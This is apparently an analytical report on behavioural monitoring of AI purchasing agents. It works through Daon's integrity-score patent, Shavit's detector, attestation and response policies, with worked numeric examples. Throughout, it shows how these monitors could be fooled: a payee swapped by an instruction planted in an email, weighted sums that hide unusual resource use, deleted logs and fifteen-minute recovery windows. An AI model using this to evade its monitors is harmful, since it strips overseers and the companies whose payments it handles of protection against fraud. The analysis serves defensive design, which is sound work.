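Suppose the purchasing agent's graph has five tools: inbox search, invoice reader, calendar, supplier register and bank. Edges join the search to the invoice reader and the calendar, the invoice reader to the calendar and the register, and the register to the bank. A walk has just moved from the search to the invoice reader. Each possible next step has a weight that depends on its distance from the search:

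- going back to the search has weight 1/*p*
- going to the calendar, which is also joined to the search, has weight 1
- going to the register, which is not joined to the search, has weight 1/*q*

The patent's example sets the return parameter *p* to 10 and the in-out parameter *q* to 0.5. This gives weights of 0.1, 1 and 2, and dividing each by their total of 3.1 gives probabilities of about 3%, 32% and 65%. The walk therefore tends to move outwards and is unlikely to double back. If the edges have their own weights, the software multiplies those by the weights above.

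The software takes ten walks of 80 steps from every node. For five tools this gives about 4,000 visits. It then adjusts the vectors so that each tool's vector *f* predicts which tools turn up within ten steps of it:

Pr(*n* | *u*) = exp(*f*(*n*)·*f*(*u*)) / Σᵥ exp(*f*(*v*)·*f*(*u*))

Here *u* is the tool whose neighbours the model predicts, *n* is a tool that appeared near it, and the sum is over all the tools. In the patent's example, each vector has 64 numbers.

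The walk length, number of walks and window are the same as in Grover and Leskovec's experiments, but their graphs were much larger. They classified nodes in networks of 3,890 to 10,312 nodes, and even their small illustration, the characters of *Les Misérables*, had 77. With five tools, a ten-step window covers most of the graph wherever the walk is, so every tool appears near every other. The method would also use 320 numbers to describe a graph with at most ten connections. Grover and Leskovec chose *p* and *q* separately for each network, using labelled data and trying values from 0.25 to 4. The patent's *p* of 10 is outside that range.

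The patent represents a session as the mean of the vectors of the tools the agent visited. With two numbers per tool instead of 64, the vectors might be (1, 0) for the search, (0.8, 0.6) for the invoice reader, (0.6, 0.8) for the register and (0, 1) for the bank. A session that uses each tool once has the mean (0.6, 0.6). If the agent skips the register and pays without checking the account, the mean is about (0.6, 0.53). The cosine similarity between the two means is 0.998, so leaving out the most important check barely affects the score.

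The mean has a more basic limitation. It equals the sum of each tool's vector multiplied by that tool's share of the calls:

session vector = Σ share(*t*) × *f*(*t*)

Once the tool vectors are fixed, the session's vector depends only on each tool's share of the session. An agent that pays before looking up the account gets the same vector as one that looks up the account first, because averaging discards the order recorded in the graph.

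The vectors help identify interchangeable tools. If the company replaces its inbox search with a new one that has the same place in the workflow, node2vec should give the two tools similar vectors, and sessions that use the new one will still score as normal. With plain shares, the new tool would count as completely unfamiliar. But the new tool has no vector until someone retrains the model. Retraining also changes the vectors of all the old tools, because the formula depends only on products between vectors and fits equally well if the whole set is rotated. The engineer then has to recalculate the baseline too.

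The patent's method estimates the baseline's centroid and covariance from at least one thousand authorised sessions. The covariance describes how sessions normally vary around the centroid. With five tools whose shares must add up to 1, sessions can vary in only four independent directions, so most of a 64-by-64 covariance matrix would be redundant.

*GRADE* (2026), a study of graphs built from agents' runs, found that graph neural networks did worse than a small set of simple graph features. Its comparison does not show why.

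### The time between calls

Daon's patent summarises the gaps between calls with an exponentially weighted moving average. After each new gap *x*, the software updates the average *z* with a fixed weight, for example 0.2:

*z*(new) = 0.2 *x* + 0.8 *z*(old)

Suppose the moving average of the gaps is 4 seconds and the next gap lasts 1 second. The average falls to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4 seconds. Another 1-second gap lowers it to 2.92 seconds. In an ordinary average over a thousand gaps, the same two short gaps would lower the result by 0.006 seconds. The patent's method compares the moving average with a baseline from a rolling window of at least one thousand samples and converts the difference into a confidence score, which could run from 0 to 1.

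Recent gaps quickly outweigh earlier ones in the moving average. Ten 1-second gaps in a row would bring it down to about 1.3 seconds, but ten more gaps of the usual 4 seconds would bring it back to 3.7. The software therefore has to check the average throughout the session, because the final value may not reflect what happened in the middle.

An average also can't distinguish a steady rhythm from a burst followed by a long pause. Shavit therefore uses four statistics: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. Variance measures how widely the gaps are spread. To calculate skewness, the software subtracts the mean from each gap, divides by the standard deviation, cubes the results and averages them. It is positive when a few gaps are much longer than the rest. Kurtosis uses the fourth power instead of the cube, so extreme gaps dominate it even more. These two sets of gaps have the same mean:

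| Gaps in seconds | Mean | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4, 6, 6 | 4 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 16 | 4 | 36 | 1.5 | 3.25 |

In a short window, one pause can entirely determine the skewness and kurtosis. If the 16-second gap in the second row lasted an hour instead, the skewness would still be 1.5 and the kurtosis 3.25, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the length of the pause, and only the mean and variance would change.

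All of these numbers can change while the manager and her requests stay the same. The provider may move the agent to a faster model, or its servers may be busy on Monday morning. Even the same model takes varying amounts of time on the same type of job. In Shavit's experiments, a language model read each user's request and planned which tools to use, which took a median of 3.6 seconds but more than 5.7 seconds in one case out of twenty. Longer invoices also take longer to process, and the bank's own software can be slow to reply.

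Running calls in parallel has an even larger effect on timing. An agent that looks up four suppliers one after another might leave 2 seconds between calls. If an update made it send all four requests at once, the gaps would be close to zero. A timing baseline from the week before would no longer fit, even though the agent still makes the same four look-ups for the same person.

The manager influences the timing in some ways. A bigger job gives the agent longer documents to read, and when the agent stops to ask her a question, the gap between calls includes the time she takes to answer. But an intruder who takes over her session gets the same model on the same servers, and the agent may never ask the intruder a question. In Shavit's tests, the experimenter assigned each of the twelve simulated principals a personal timing scale, so the tests can't show whether real people leave a recognisable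 rhythm in their agents' calls.

If the trace records when each call finished, the software can separate the bank's delay from the model's, which removes some of the noise. It can also count tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Token counts don't rise when a server is busy, although they can still change with the model. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in systems of several agents, records the mean, minimum, maximum and spread of both call durations and token counts. Timing could help expose a swapped model or an agent stuck in a loop, but it is weak evidence about who gave the instruction.

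### What the agent reaches

A resource, in Daon's patent, is any data or service that the agent can read, write, invoke or modify. The patent represents the resources in a session as a fixed list of ones and zeros, with one place for each resource, and compares lists with the Jaccard index. The index divides the number of resources that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

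Suppose the agent normally uses mail, the calendar, contacts and invoices, and today uses mail, contacts, invoices and payroll. The two sets share three of five distinct resources, so their Jaccard index is 0.6.

The index is good at spotting an agent that uses new resources, but it penalises missing resources as well as additional ones. The table compares four possible sessions with the same baseline. Its last column gives a one-sided alternative, the fraction of today's resources that are also in the baseline.

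| Resources used today | Jaccard index | Fraction already in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, contacts, invoices, payroll | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Mail, calendar, contacts, invoices, payroll | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mail, contacts, invoices | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Mail, invoices | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The Jaccard index rates an agent that does its usual work and then opens the payroll files (0.80) as more normal than one that has no reason to check the calendar (0.75). A short session with only mail and invoices scores lowest, although it contains nothing new. The one-sided measure treats both harmless sessions as fully normal. It still counts payroll as one resource among several, so an engineer may also want to give sensitive resources more weight. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* describes a similar step for language models' answers, in which the analyst assigns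 each answer a severity before calculating a measure of risk.

Neither measure counts how much the agent takes. Opening one invoice and opening four thousand both set the invoice entry to 1. A company can define resources more finely, for example with a separate entry for each supplier's bank account. It would then notice a payment to an unfamiliar account, as long as the fixed list has an entry for new ones. But the Jaccard index works badly with such a long list. If the baseline contains all forty of the manager's suppliers and the agent pays four of them in an ordinary session, the index is only 4/40, or 0.1. The one-sided measure gives the same session a score of 1, which falls to 0.75 if one of the four payees is new.

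### How varied the arguments are

Tool names and resources leave out most of what the agent asked for. In Zavrak's tests, a classifier that received mainly the tool names and the lengths of the responses reached an AUROC of about 0.64. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad session above a randomly chosen good one, and guessing gives 0.5. When the classifier received encodings of the arguments and responses instead, its AUROC rose to 0.89. The classifier was trained on labelled attacks, so this result shows that the contents carry useful information, but not that distance from a baseline can extract it.

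Shavit reduces the arguments of each tool to their entropy, which measures how evenly the calls are spread over different values:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Suppose the agent makes ten payments, split four, three, two and one among four suppliers. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is about 1.85 bits. The entropy would be 0 if all ten payments went to one account, and log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, if each went to a different account. A hijacked agent that sent the same file to dozens of addresses would therefore stand out, and so might one that suddenly paid everything into a single account.

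But entropy depends only on the shares, not on which values they belong to. If a fraudster's account replaces the account of the supplier who gets two payments, the shares are still 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is still 1.85 bits. The entropy therefore doesn't show which account Thursday's payment goes to, which the manager would want to check.

Entropy is also informative only when the window contains several calls to the same tool, because a tool that appears once always has an entropy of 0, whatever its argument. Shavit's full list contains a frequency and an entropy for every tool, the four timing statistics and three numbers from a separate check of the calls against the user's request. An agent with 28 tools therefore gets 63 numbers from a window of 20 calls, and many of the entropies will be 0 because the agent hardly used those tools. Amounts of money cause the opposite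 problem. Almost every invoice is for a different sum, so the entropy is always near its maximum unless the software first groups the amounts into ranges.

*Agent Drift* keeps track of the values themselves. It compares the distribution of each tool's arguments in different periods with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same type of sum that appears in the two halves of the Jensen–Shannon formula. With *q* for today's shares and *p* for the baseline, it is

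*D*(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

This does react to a new payee, but far too strongly, because the new account has a baseline share of 0, so the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Engineers usually avoid this by reserving a small share for values they haven't seen. If they reserve 1% and the new payee receives one payment in ten, it contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.01), or about 0.33 bits. If they reserve 0.1%, it contributes about 0.66 bits, so the size of the reaction depends largely on a number the engineer picked. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem because the middle list is never zero where either of the others is positive, and the same payee would add a fixed 0.05 bits.

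### What the agent plans to do

The last of Daon's signals compares plans, which the patent describes as the outputs the agent predicts, such as files and side effects. A text encoder turns the plan into an embedding, which has 384 numbers in the patent's example. The encoder is frozen (not retrained), so the same plan always gets the same numbers. The software then computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new plan and a baseline plan for the same person and capability.

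An encoder has a real advantage over comparing words. The manager's agent may write "transfer the money" one week and "pay the invoice" the next, and an encoder should place the two close together because it has learned which texts mean similar things. The payee can get lost in the process. Take these two plans:

- Look up supplier's bank details, pay invoice 2041 to **Hallam**, email receipt, mark it as settled.
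- Look up supplier's bank details, pay invoice 2041 to **Halden**, email receipt, mark it as settled.

The two plans each have sixteen different words and share fifteen of them. If each plan's vector had a 1 for every word in the plan and a 0 for every other word, the cosine would be 15/16, or about 0.94. An encoder doesn't count words, but it also summarises the whole plan in one vector, and nearly everything in the two plans is identical.

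Researchers have measured the effect most directly in semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is close enough to an earlier one. These caches are similar in structure to a baseline check. *SemanticALLI* (2026) describes two requests for a revenue chart that differ only in the name of the metric. Their cosine similarity is about 0.96, although the metrics are incompatible. The encoder used there represents each request with 3,072 numbers, eight times as many as the encoder in the patent.

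*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) used 200 queries to test a cache that stores answers to questions about company data. For 146 of them, the stored answer was wrong because the query differed in a detail such as the region or period. All 146 passed the similarity threshold and were rejected only by later checks of these details. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested a similarity-based cache on instructions that shared a structure but named different items, and every answer the cache reused was wrong.

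Changing a detail can change a text's vector less than rewording it does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between two versions of a long sentence about university grants that differ only in the added words "very well". Negating one of the sentences gives 0.98, so the opposite meaning counts as closer than a harmless change of tone. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that no threshold can fix this because the scores of good and bad matches overlap in practice.

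Encoders can miss differences in amounts as well as names. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, which are common on invoices, the average was exactly 50%. MiniLM-L6, a popular encoder that turns each text into 384 numbers, scored 50.4% on those. Some larger encoders did much better in certain formats, and one reached 74% on decimals such as 0.8.

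Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found a likely reason. They tested 24 encoders on phrases such as "5 meters", and similarity depended more on how a number was written than on its size. Two of the most downloaded encoders rated 2.5 metres as closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. Across all 24, the encoders ranked pairs of distances correctly 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Training a simple model to give more weight to the useful parts of the embedding made little difference, so a company probably couldn't fix this just by adjusting the similarity formula.

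The evidence on how embeddings handle names is more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) used 50 people with different surnames whose first names were all forms of John, and reports that embeddings make it difficult to tell similar names from identical ones. However, *What is in a name?* (2025) found that encoders can give names too much weight, with shared character names affecting the similarity of short stories more than a shared plot did. If so, a plan involving a different but honest supplier could look more unusual than it should. A payee can also appear under several spellings, and *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) found that four encoders, including MiniLM-L6, could not cleanly separate variants of a technical term from different terms.

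None of these studies tested agents' plans with an altered payee, so the exact size of the effect there is unknown. A better encoder would also leave one problem unsolved. The manager pays forty suppliers, and the baseline has to accept a plan to pay any of them, so the threshold must allow for the distance that a change of supplier creates. A fraudster posing as a forty-first supplier with an ordinary name would create about the same distance, so the check would accept that plan too.

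The caches in *SemanticALLI* and *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* use similarity only to find candidates and then compare the important details exactly, which suggests a more promising design. For a payment, the software would take the payee, account and amount from the plan and look them up in the supplier register. This is an ordinary database query and needs no model of the manager's behaviour. The embedding could still help detect a payment plan that unexpectedly includes exporting the contact list.

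The software would have to repeat the exact check on the payment call itself, because the agent may not do what it planned. If the agent writes its plan before opening the supplier's email, an instruction planted in the email can change the account number in the call without changing the plan or its similarity score.

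## How scores are combined and what an alarm triggers

An agent's tool calls can look normal while its use of resources does not, so the software needs a rule for weighing one measurement against another. The method in Daon's patent adds similarity scores, while Shavit's detector calculates how far the whole set of measurements lies from the centre of normal behaviour. Both methods produce a single number, which the software compares with a threshold.

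### Adding up the scores

Daon's February 2026 patent, *Methods and systems for maintaining behavioral integrity of autonomous artificial intelligence agents*, calls its single number the integrity score, *S*. It is a weighted sum of up to three other scores:

*S* = α*A* + β*H* + γ*R*

- *A*, the agent similarity score, combines the scores for the tool-call graph, timing, resources and plan.
- *H* measures how well the person's own behaviour, such as typing, matches the Baseline Persona Model.
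- *R*, the attestation score, measures how well the evidence about the running software matches what the company expects.

The weights α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A simpler version of the formula leaves out β*H*, for example when the system has no recent data on the person.

Suppose a session of the purchasing agent scores 0.90 for the tool-call graph, 0.73 for timing, 0.60 for resources and 0.85 for the plan. The resource score is low because the agent opened the payroll files and never used the calendar. With equal weights, the four scores average to *A* = 0.77. The manager's typing matched her model well, so *H* = 0.95, and the software is the approved version, so *R* = 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3,

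*S* = 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.875.

If the company accepts values of *S* within 0.90 ± 0.06, the session passes. If it checked only *A*, accepting 0.88 ± 0.08, the session would fail, because 0.77 is below 0.80. All these scores, weights and bands are invented. The patent recommends no weights, and its description reports no experiment that could help a company choose them.

Because the scores are added together, good results for typing and software offset the payroll files' effect on the resource score. The resource score has a weight of only 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5%, in *S*. If the other scores stayed the same, the agent could use its four normal resources plus eight unfamiliar ones, and *S* would still be 0.842, just inside the band. This is a particular problem when a planted email hijacks the agent, because the typing and software are genuine, so *H* and *R* stay high.

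Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, describe the same weakness in their tool, which scores completed agent runs on ten dimensions and takes a weighted average. With the default weights, an agent that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would average 92. They therefore cap the total at 30 when security, faithfulness to the results from the agent's tools, or consistency of execution scores below 30. They have not yet calibrated the weights against data. The cap helps only with severe failures, and a resource score of 0.60 would not trigger it.

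Another option is to use the lowest of the four scores as *A*. The patent would allow this, since it requires only that *A* never falls when one of its components rises. A low score caused by the payroll files would then count in full, but so would one caused by a slow server on a Monday morning.

The patent also lets the software omit a score when the data behind it is missing or poor. Without the resource score, the other three average 0.83, and *A* passes its band too. Someone could therefore improve the agent's score by deleting the resource log. Sharif guards against this by numbering each agent's events, so that a gap in the sequence can trigger an alert.

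The timing score of 0.73 is the most arbitrary number in the example, because the patent gives no formula for turning a change in timing into a score. Suppose the moving average of the gaps is 0.8 standard deviations below its usual value. One engineer might use the height of the bell curve at that point relative to its peak, which is 0.73. Another might use the probability of a deviation at least that large, which is 0.42. With the second formula, *S* falls to 0.837 and the session fails. The second engineer would also need to calculate a new band, because scores from the two formulas are not comparable.

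Other proposals for scoring agents also use weighted sums. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) combines behaviour, reputation, past performance and compliance with policy. Its behaviour score is the average similarity between the agent's recent actions and the expected ones, so nineteen perfect matches and one complete mismatch would still score 0.95. Sharif (2026), in a revised draft that expires on 27 February 2027, combines an event's effect on the activity rate, the type of event, the choice of tool and the agreement with the peer group. Each implementer chooses the weights and must disclose them to alert recipients but keep them from unauthenticated parties.

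### Measuring the distance from normal

A weighted sum of separate scores does not account for which measurements normally rise and fall together. Suppose the purchasing agent makes about ten look-ups in the supplier register and ten payments a day, and each count has a standard deviation of two. The agent normally looks up an account before paying it, so the two counts have a correlation of 0.9. The table compares two days on which each count is two standard deviations from its mean.

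| Day | Look-ups | Payments | Distance ignoring correlation | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy day | 14 | 14 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Payments without checks | 6 | 14 | 2.83 | 8.94 |

On the second day, at least eight payments had no look-up of their own. A method that treats the features separately gives both days the same distance. The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936, tells them apart easily. It counts a difference for less in a direction in which normal behaviour varies a lot, and for more in a direction in which it hardly varies. In symbols,

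*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

where *x* is the list of today's measurements and *μ* is the list of their usual means. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and, elsewhere, how each pair of features varies together. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. For two features, with *z*₁ and *z*₂ as the numbers of standard deviations from the means and *ρ* as the correlation, this becomes

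*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²).

The busy day has *z*₁ = 2 and *z*₂ = 2, which gives (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2, and a distance of 2.05. On the day without checks, *z*₁ is −2, so the middle term changes sign, which gives (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80 and a distance of 8.94.

The formula breaks down if some feature, or some combination of features, never varied in the baseline, because it then has to divide by zero. This always happens with tool shares, which must add up to 1. Shavit therefore adds a small number *λ* to every variance, a step known as regularisation:

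*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

*I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If *λ* is 0.1 and the features are in units of standard deviations, the distance for the day without checks falls from 8.94 to 6.32, while the distance for the busy day hardly changes, at 2.00. Regularisation makes the calculation possible but somewhat less sensitive to odd combinations of features.

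The size of *λ* also determines how much a new action counts. If the agent has never called the payroll tool, one payroll call among twenty raises that tool's share from 0 to 0.05. This change alone produces a distance of 0.05/√0.01, or 0.5, when *λ* is 0.01, and a distance of 5 when *λ* is 0.0001. Units matter too, because adding 0.01 could double the variance of a tool's share but barely change a variance measured in seconds squared. Putting all features on a common scale first avoids this problem.

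*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method to monitor a model's internal activity instead of its tool calls. It first scales each dimension separately within each layer, ignoring correlations. It then combines the layers' scores using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which uses the data to set how strongly the covariance matrix is regularised.

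*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing whether detectors notice unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, lists two weaknesses of the Mahalanobis distance. It is sensitive to errors in the covariance matrix, and it assumes that normal data forms a roughly elliptical cloud around the mean. A purchasing agent's payments could easily violate this assumption. If the agent makes twenty payments every Friday and none on other weekdays, the mean is four per weekday. A weekday with four payments would then score as perfectly normal, even though it would be unlike any real day.

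Daon's patent compares tool-call graphs by cosine similarity, which makes no use of the covariance matrix that the patent also calls for.

### Setting the threshold

A system that measures distance can raise an alarm when the distance exceeds a limit. Daon's patent instead suggests a band of *μ* ± *kσ*, where *μ* is the mean similarity score, *σ* is a moving standard deviation that gives recent deviations more weight, and *k* is chosen by the company.

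With *k* = 2, the bands in the running example would fit the following history. The agent similarity score *A* averages 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the typing score *H* averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and *R* is always 1. If *A* and *H* vary independently, *S* averages 0.90 and its standard deviation is

√[(0.5 × 0.04)² + (0.2 × 0.11)²] ≈ 0.03.

In the session with the payroll files, *A* was 0.11 below its average, which is almost three standard deviations. *A* has a weight of 0.5, so this lowered *S* by only 0.055. The manager's typing matched better than usual, which added back 0.03. Her irregular typing had also widened the band for *S*, so the remaining fall of 0.025 looked unremarkable.

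The band has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If the agent's work matched its baseline perfectly and the manager typed as before, *A* would be 1 and *S* would be 0.99, above the limit of 0.96. An upper limit could help catch an attacker who replays a recorded session, but the patent does not mention this and says only that a range makes changes easier to detect. An honest agent would also set off the alarm when its work was most routine. The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* reacts only when its anomaly score is too high.

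The patent's wording also mismatches two scores, comparing the integrity score with a band around the mean *similarity* score. Taken literally, the software would compare *S* with the band for *A*, which runs from 0.80 to 0.96. With *H* at 0.95 and *R* at 1, *S* equals 0.5*A* + 0.49, so it would fall below the band only when *A* was under 0.62 and rise above it once *A* passed 0.94. The check would therefore accept very unusual sessions and reject some very normal ones. A band based on past integrity scores would avoid this.

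The patent allows a company to compare *A* with *A*'s own band, but in place of the check on *S*. A company that ran both checks would have caught the session with the payroll files. It would also have to decide whether sessions that fail should update *σ*. If the update gave the latest deviation a weight of 0.2, that session would increase *σ* from 0.04 to 0.06. The lower limit for *A* would fall to 0.76, so an identical session would pass the next day.

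### Learning what is normal during or before the session

The Mahalanobis distance needs estimates of *μ* and Σ, and Shavit compares two ways of getting them. A within-session baseline starts from nothing each time and learns as the agent works. It uses an algorithm that Welford published in 1962, which updates the mean and variance without storing earlier values. When value number *n* arrives, the software calculates

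mean(new) = mean(old) + (*x* − mean(old)) / *n*

*M*(new) = *M*(old) + (*x* − mean(old)) × (*x* − mean(new))

and the variance is *M*/(*n* − 1). After gaps of 4 and 6 seconds between calls, the mean is 5 and *M* is 2. A third gap of 2 seconds changes the mean to 4 and *M* to 8, so the variance is 4. For a covariance, the software multiplies the difference in one feature by the difference in another.

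A within-session baseline would work on the manager's first day, but Shavit's version gives no score until the twentieth call. In simulated sessions, it was active for 61% of the calls when a session had about 51 calls, and 10% when it had about 20. The manager's payment run has 13 calls (one inbox search, four invoices, four look-ups and four payments), so it would end before the first score.

The early scores would also depend heavily on *λ*. By the twentieth call, the software has at most twenty overlapping windows, and twenty samples can vary in at most nineteen directions. A 28-tool agent has 63 features, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 44 directions, and *λ* alone determines how much a change in any of them counts. Separately, if an intruder were at the laptop from the first call, the software would learn his behaviour as normal.

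A cross-session baseline comes from the principal's earlier sessions, so it can expose an intruder who is present from the start of the current one. Shavit used 24 training sessions of 20 to 30 tasks for each simulated principal. A manager who made five requests every working day would need about 120 working days, or nearly six months, to make that many requests. The 24 sessions contain about 51 calls each, or some 1,200 in total, enough to fill about 60 separate windows of 20 calls. That is little data for estimating how 63 features vary together, which may be why Shavit regularises this version more strongly, with a *λ* of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

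On a new day, the cross-session detector still has to wait for twenty calls to fill its window. It could score partly filled windows instead, but tool shares vary more by chance in those. Its training sessions also have to be free of attacks. Shavit could guarantee this because he had assembled the sessions himself, but a company can't be sure that nobody misused the manager's agent during those six months.

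### What attestation adds

A behavioural check can notice that an agent has changed only after the agent has acted differently, and it often can't identify the cause. Runtime attestation can show that the wrong model is running before the agent makes its first payment. Daon's patent lists four checks that could contribute to *R*:

- A protected part of the processor issues a signed report on the software it is running. The signature must come from an approved hardware platform, and the system might reject reports more than ten minutes old.
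- The hash of the container image, which is the package that holds the agent's software, must match a registry.
- The list of software components may differ from an earlier list only in ways the company's policy accepts.
- The hash of the model's weights must match a registry of models.

A replacement model would have a different hash even if it imitated the old one well enough to keep every similarity score normal. A company that rents its model over the internet can't compute this hash itself, so the provider would have to supply the evidence.

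The language model's instructions matter as much as its weights. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, therefore requires that others be able to check both the model and its prompt. Daon's four checks do not mention the prompt. If the company kept the agent's standing instructions outside the container, an attacker could change "use the account in the supplier register" to "use the account on the invoice", and all four checks would still pass.

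Attestation fits poorly into a weighted sum. Suppose *R* is the share of checks that pass, and only the check on the model's weights fails, so *R* is 0.75. With *A* at its usual 0.88 and *H* at 0.95, *S* would be 0.855, and an unapproved model would pass because it had behaved normally so far. The patent can prevent this by letting a failed attestation score trigger restrictions on its own.

### From an alarm to a response

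Daon's system also evaluates written rules at three checkpoints, which the patent calls discover, invoke and runtime. The rules can allow the agent to continue, allow it with modifications or deny it. A failed integrity score also results in modifications. In the patent's flowchart, the software checks for a denial only if the score has passed. An agent that failed both checks would therefore keep working with reduced permissions, while one that failed only the rules would have to stop. Checking for a denial first would be safer, and the patent does allow the steps to run in other orders.

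The table lists the main responses and how they might affect Thursday's payment to an unfamiliar account.

| Response | Example in the patent | Possible effect on Thursday's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter permissions | Reduce the time limit by a factor of 0.5, or from 0.1 to 0.9 depending on how far the score missed | Might prevent a second payment |
| Narrower credentials | Let the agent draft emails but not send them | A similar limit would let the agent prepare the payment but not submit it |
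| Sandbox | Restrict what the agent can read, change or send out | Could block the payment while the agent continued reading invoices |
| Renewed authentication | Ask the person to authenticate again after repeated bursts of calls | Could stop an intruder, but the manager would pass the check during a hijack |
| Rollback | Replace the current model of the person with an earlier snapshot | None |

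Most of these responses limit what the agent does next. The patent suggests calculating the agent score periodically to smooth out brief spikes, but this would also smooth out the spike from a single fraudulent payment. To stop that payment, the system has to act before the bank receives the call. In an example from Daon's July statement, an agent may prepare a draft, but the person must approve an irreversible transaction at the moment of action.

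A fixed limit may also have a stronger effect than a score. One permission in the patent allows payments only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. It would have stopped Thursday evening's payment even if the manager had urgently needed to pay a new supplier.

Other designs also reduce an agent's authority in steps. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes mandatory oversight and caps on transaction values for agents with low trust, and minimal intervention for those with a good reputation. Google's patent *A Multi-Layered Framework for Behavioral Governance of Non-Deterministic AI Agents* (2026) includes "authority decay", which limits an agent's power when confidence in it drops.

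Daon's system can restore permissions after several good intervals, such as three five-minute intervals. It may also require the person to authenticate again. One passage of the patent requires both *A* and *S* to pass, while another accepts either. The second passage also requires only that the score meet or exceed the threshold, so a score too high for the alarm band would count as good during recovery.

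Fifteen minutes is a short test for an agent that pays invoices once a week. A hijacked agent could do nothing unusual in that time and regain its payment permission while the planted email was still in the inbox. The restrictions can also make an uncompromised agent's work look abnormal, which delays its recovery. For instance, if the sandbox blocks the calendar, an otherwise normal session gets a resource score of 0.75.

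In *AgentCap*, Suresh and Gao (2026) built a system in which trust recovers based on the agent's actions rather than elapsed time. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. An anomalous outcome multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal one closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. An outcome is anomalous if the system refuses the agent's request or if the surrounding software labels a completed call as anomalous. Three anomalies in a row reduce the starting score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses its permission to make changes after the second anomaly and enters a sandbox after the third.

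In Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy, each payment needs a new permission, which lasts 30 seconds, covers one call and requires a trust score of at least 0.8. After a single anomaly, the purchasing agent would therefore need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay another invoice. Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings, and the system sandboxed the agent after one to ten anomalies, depending on the combination. The legitimate request in each trial still succeeded. The system relies on other software to label completed calls, so these trials tested how quickly it responds to anomalies, not how well a behavioural baseline finds them.

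When someone confirms that an agent is misbehaving, Sharif's revised draft requires a central registry to revoke the agent's identity and those of any agents it has created. But the draft recommends that software receiving revocation notices keep a local copy of the revocation list, which may be up to 24 hours old for critical uses and seven days old for others. Software that enforces the company's payment rules could therefore keep accepting a revoked purchasing agent for up to a day.

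## What the experiments found

Very few researchers have tested whether an agent's activity reveals who is instructing it. But since about 2000, others have tried to recognise people by the commands recorded under their accounts. Those experiments show how well behavioural baselines work when a person uses the computer without an agent.

### Impostors at a Unix terminal

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users of the Unix operating system. Some users took a few days to produce that many, and others took months. For privacy reasons, the records contained only command names, so they could show that someone had opened a file but not which one. Similarly, a list of tool names shows that an agent made a payment but not to whom.

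The team picked 50 users at random as victims and built a profile of each from their first 5,000 commands. They divided each victim's remaining commands into 100 blocks of 100 and inserted blocks from the other 20 users, who served as impostors. Each genuine block had a 1% chance of being followed by an impostor's block, and each impostor's block had an 80% chance of being followed by another from the same impostor. This produced 40 intrusions. Half lasted four blocks or fewer, and 21 of the victims had none. The people running the detectors did not know where the intrusions were.

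The table compares six methods. The true-positive rate is the share of the impostors' blocks that a method flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine blocks it flagged.

| Method | What it looks for | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that are new for this user and rare among all users | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| IPAM | Commands that the user's habits do not predict | 41.1% | 2.7% |
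| Hybrid multistep Markov | Unusual longer sequences, or unusual commands | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Sequence-Match | Runs of ten commands unlike any in the profile | 36.8% | 3.7% |
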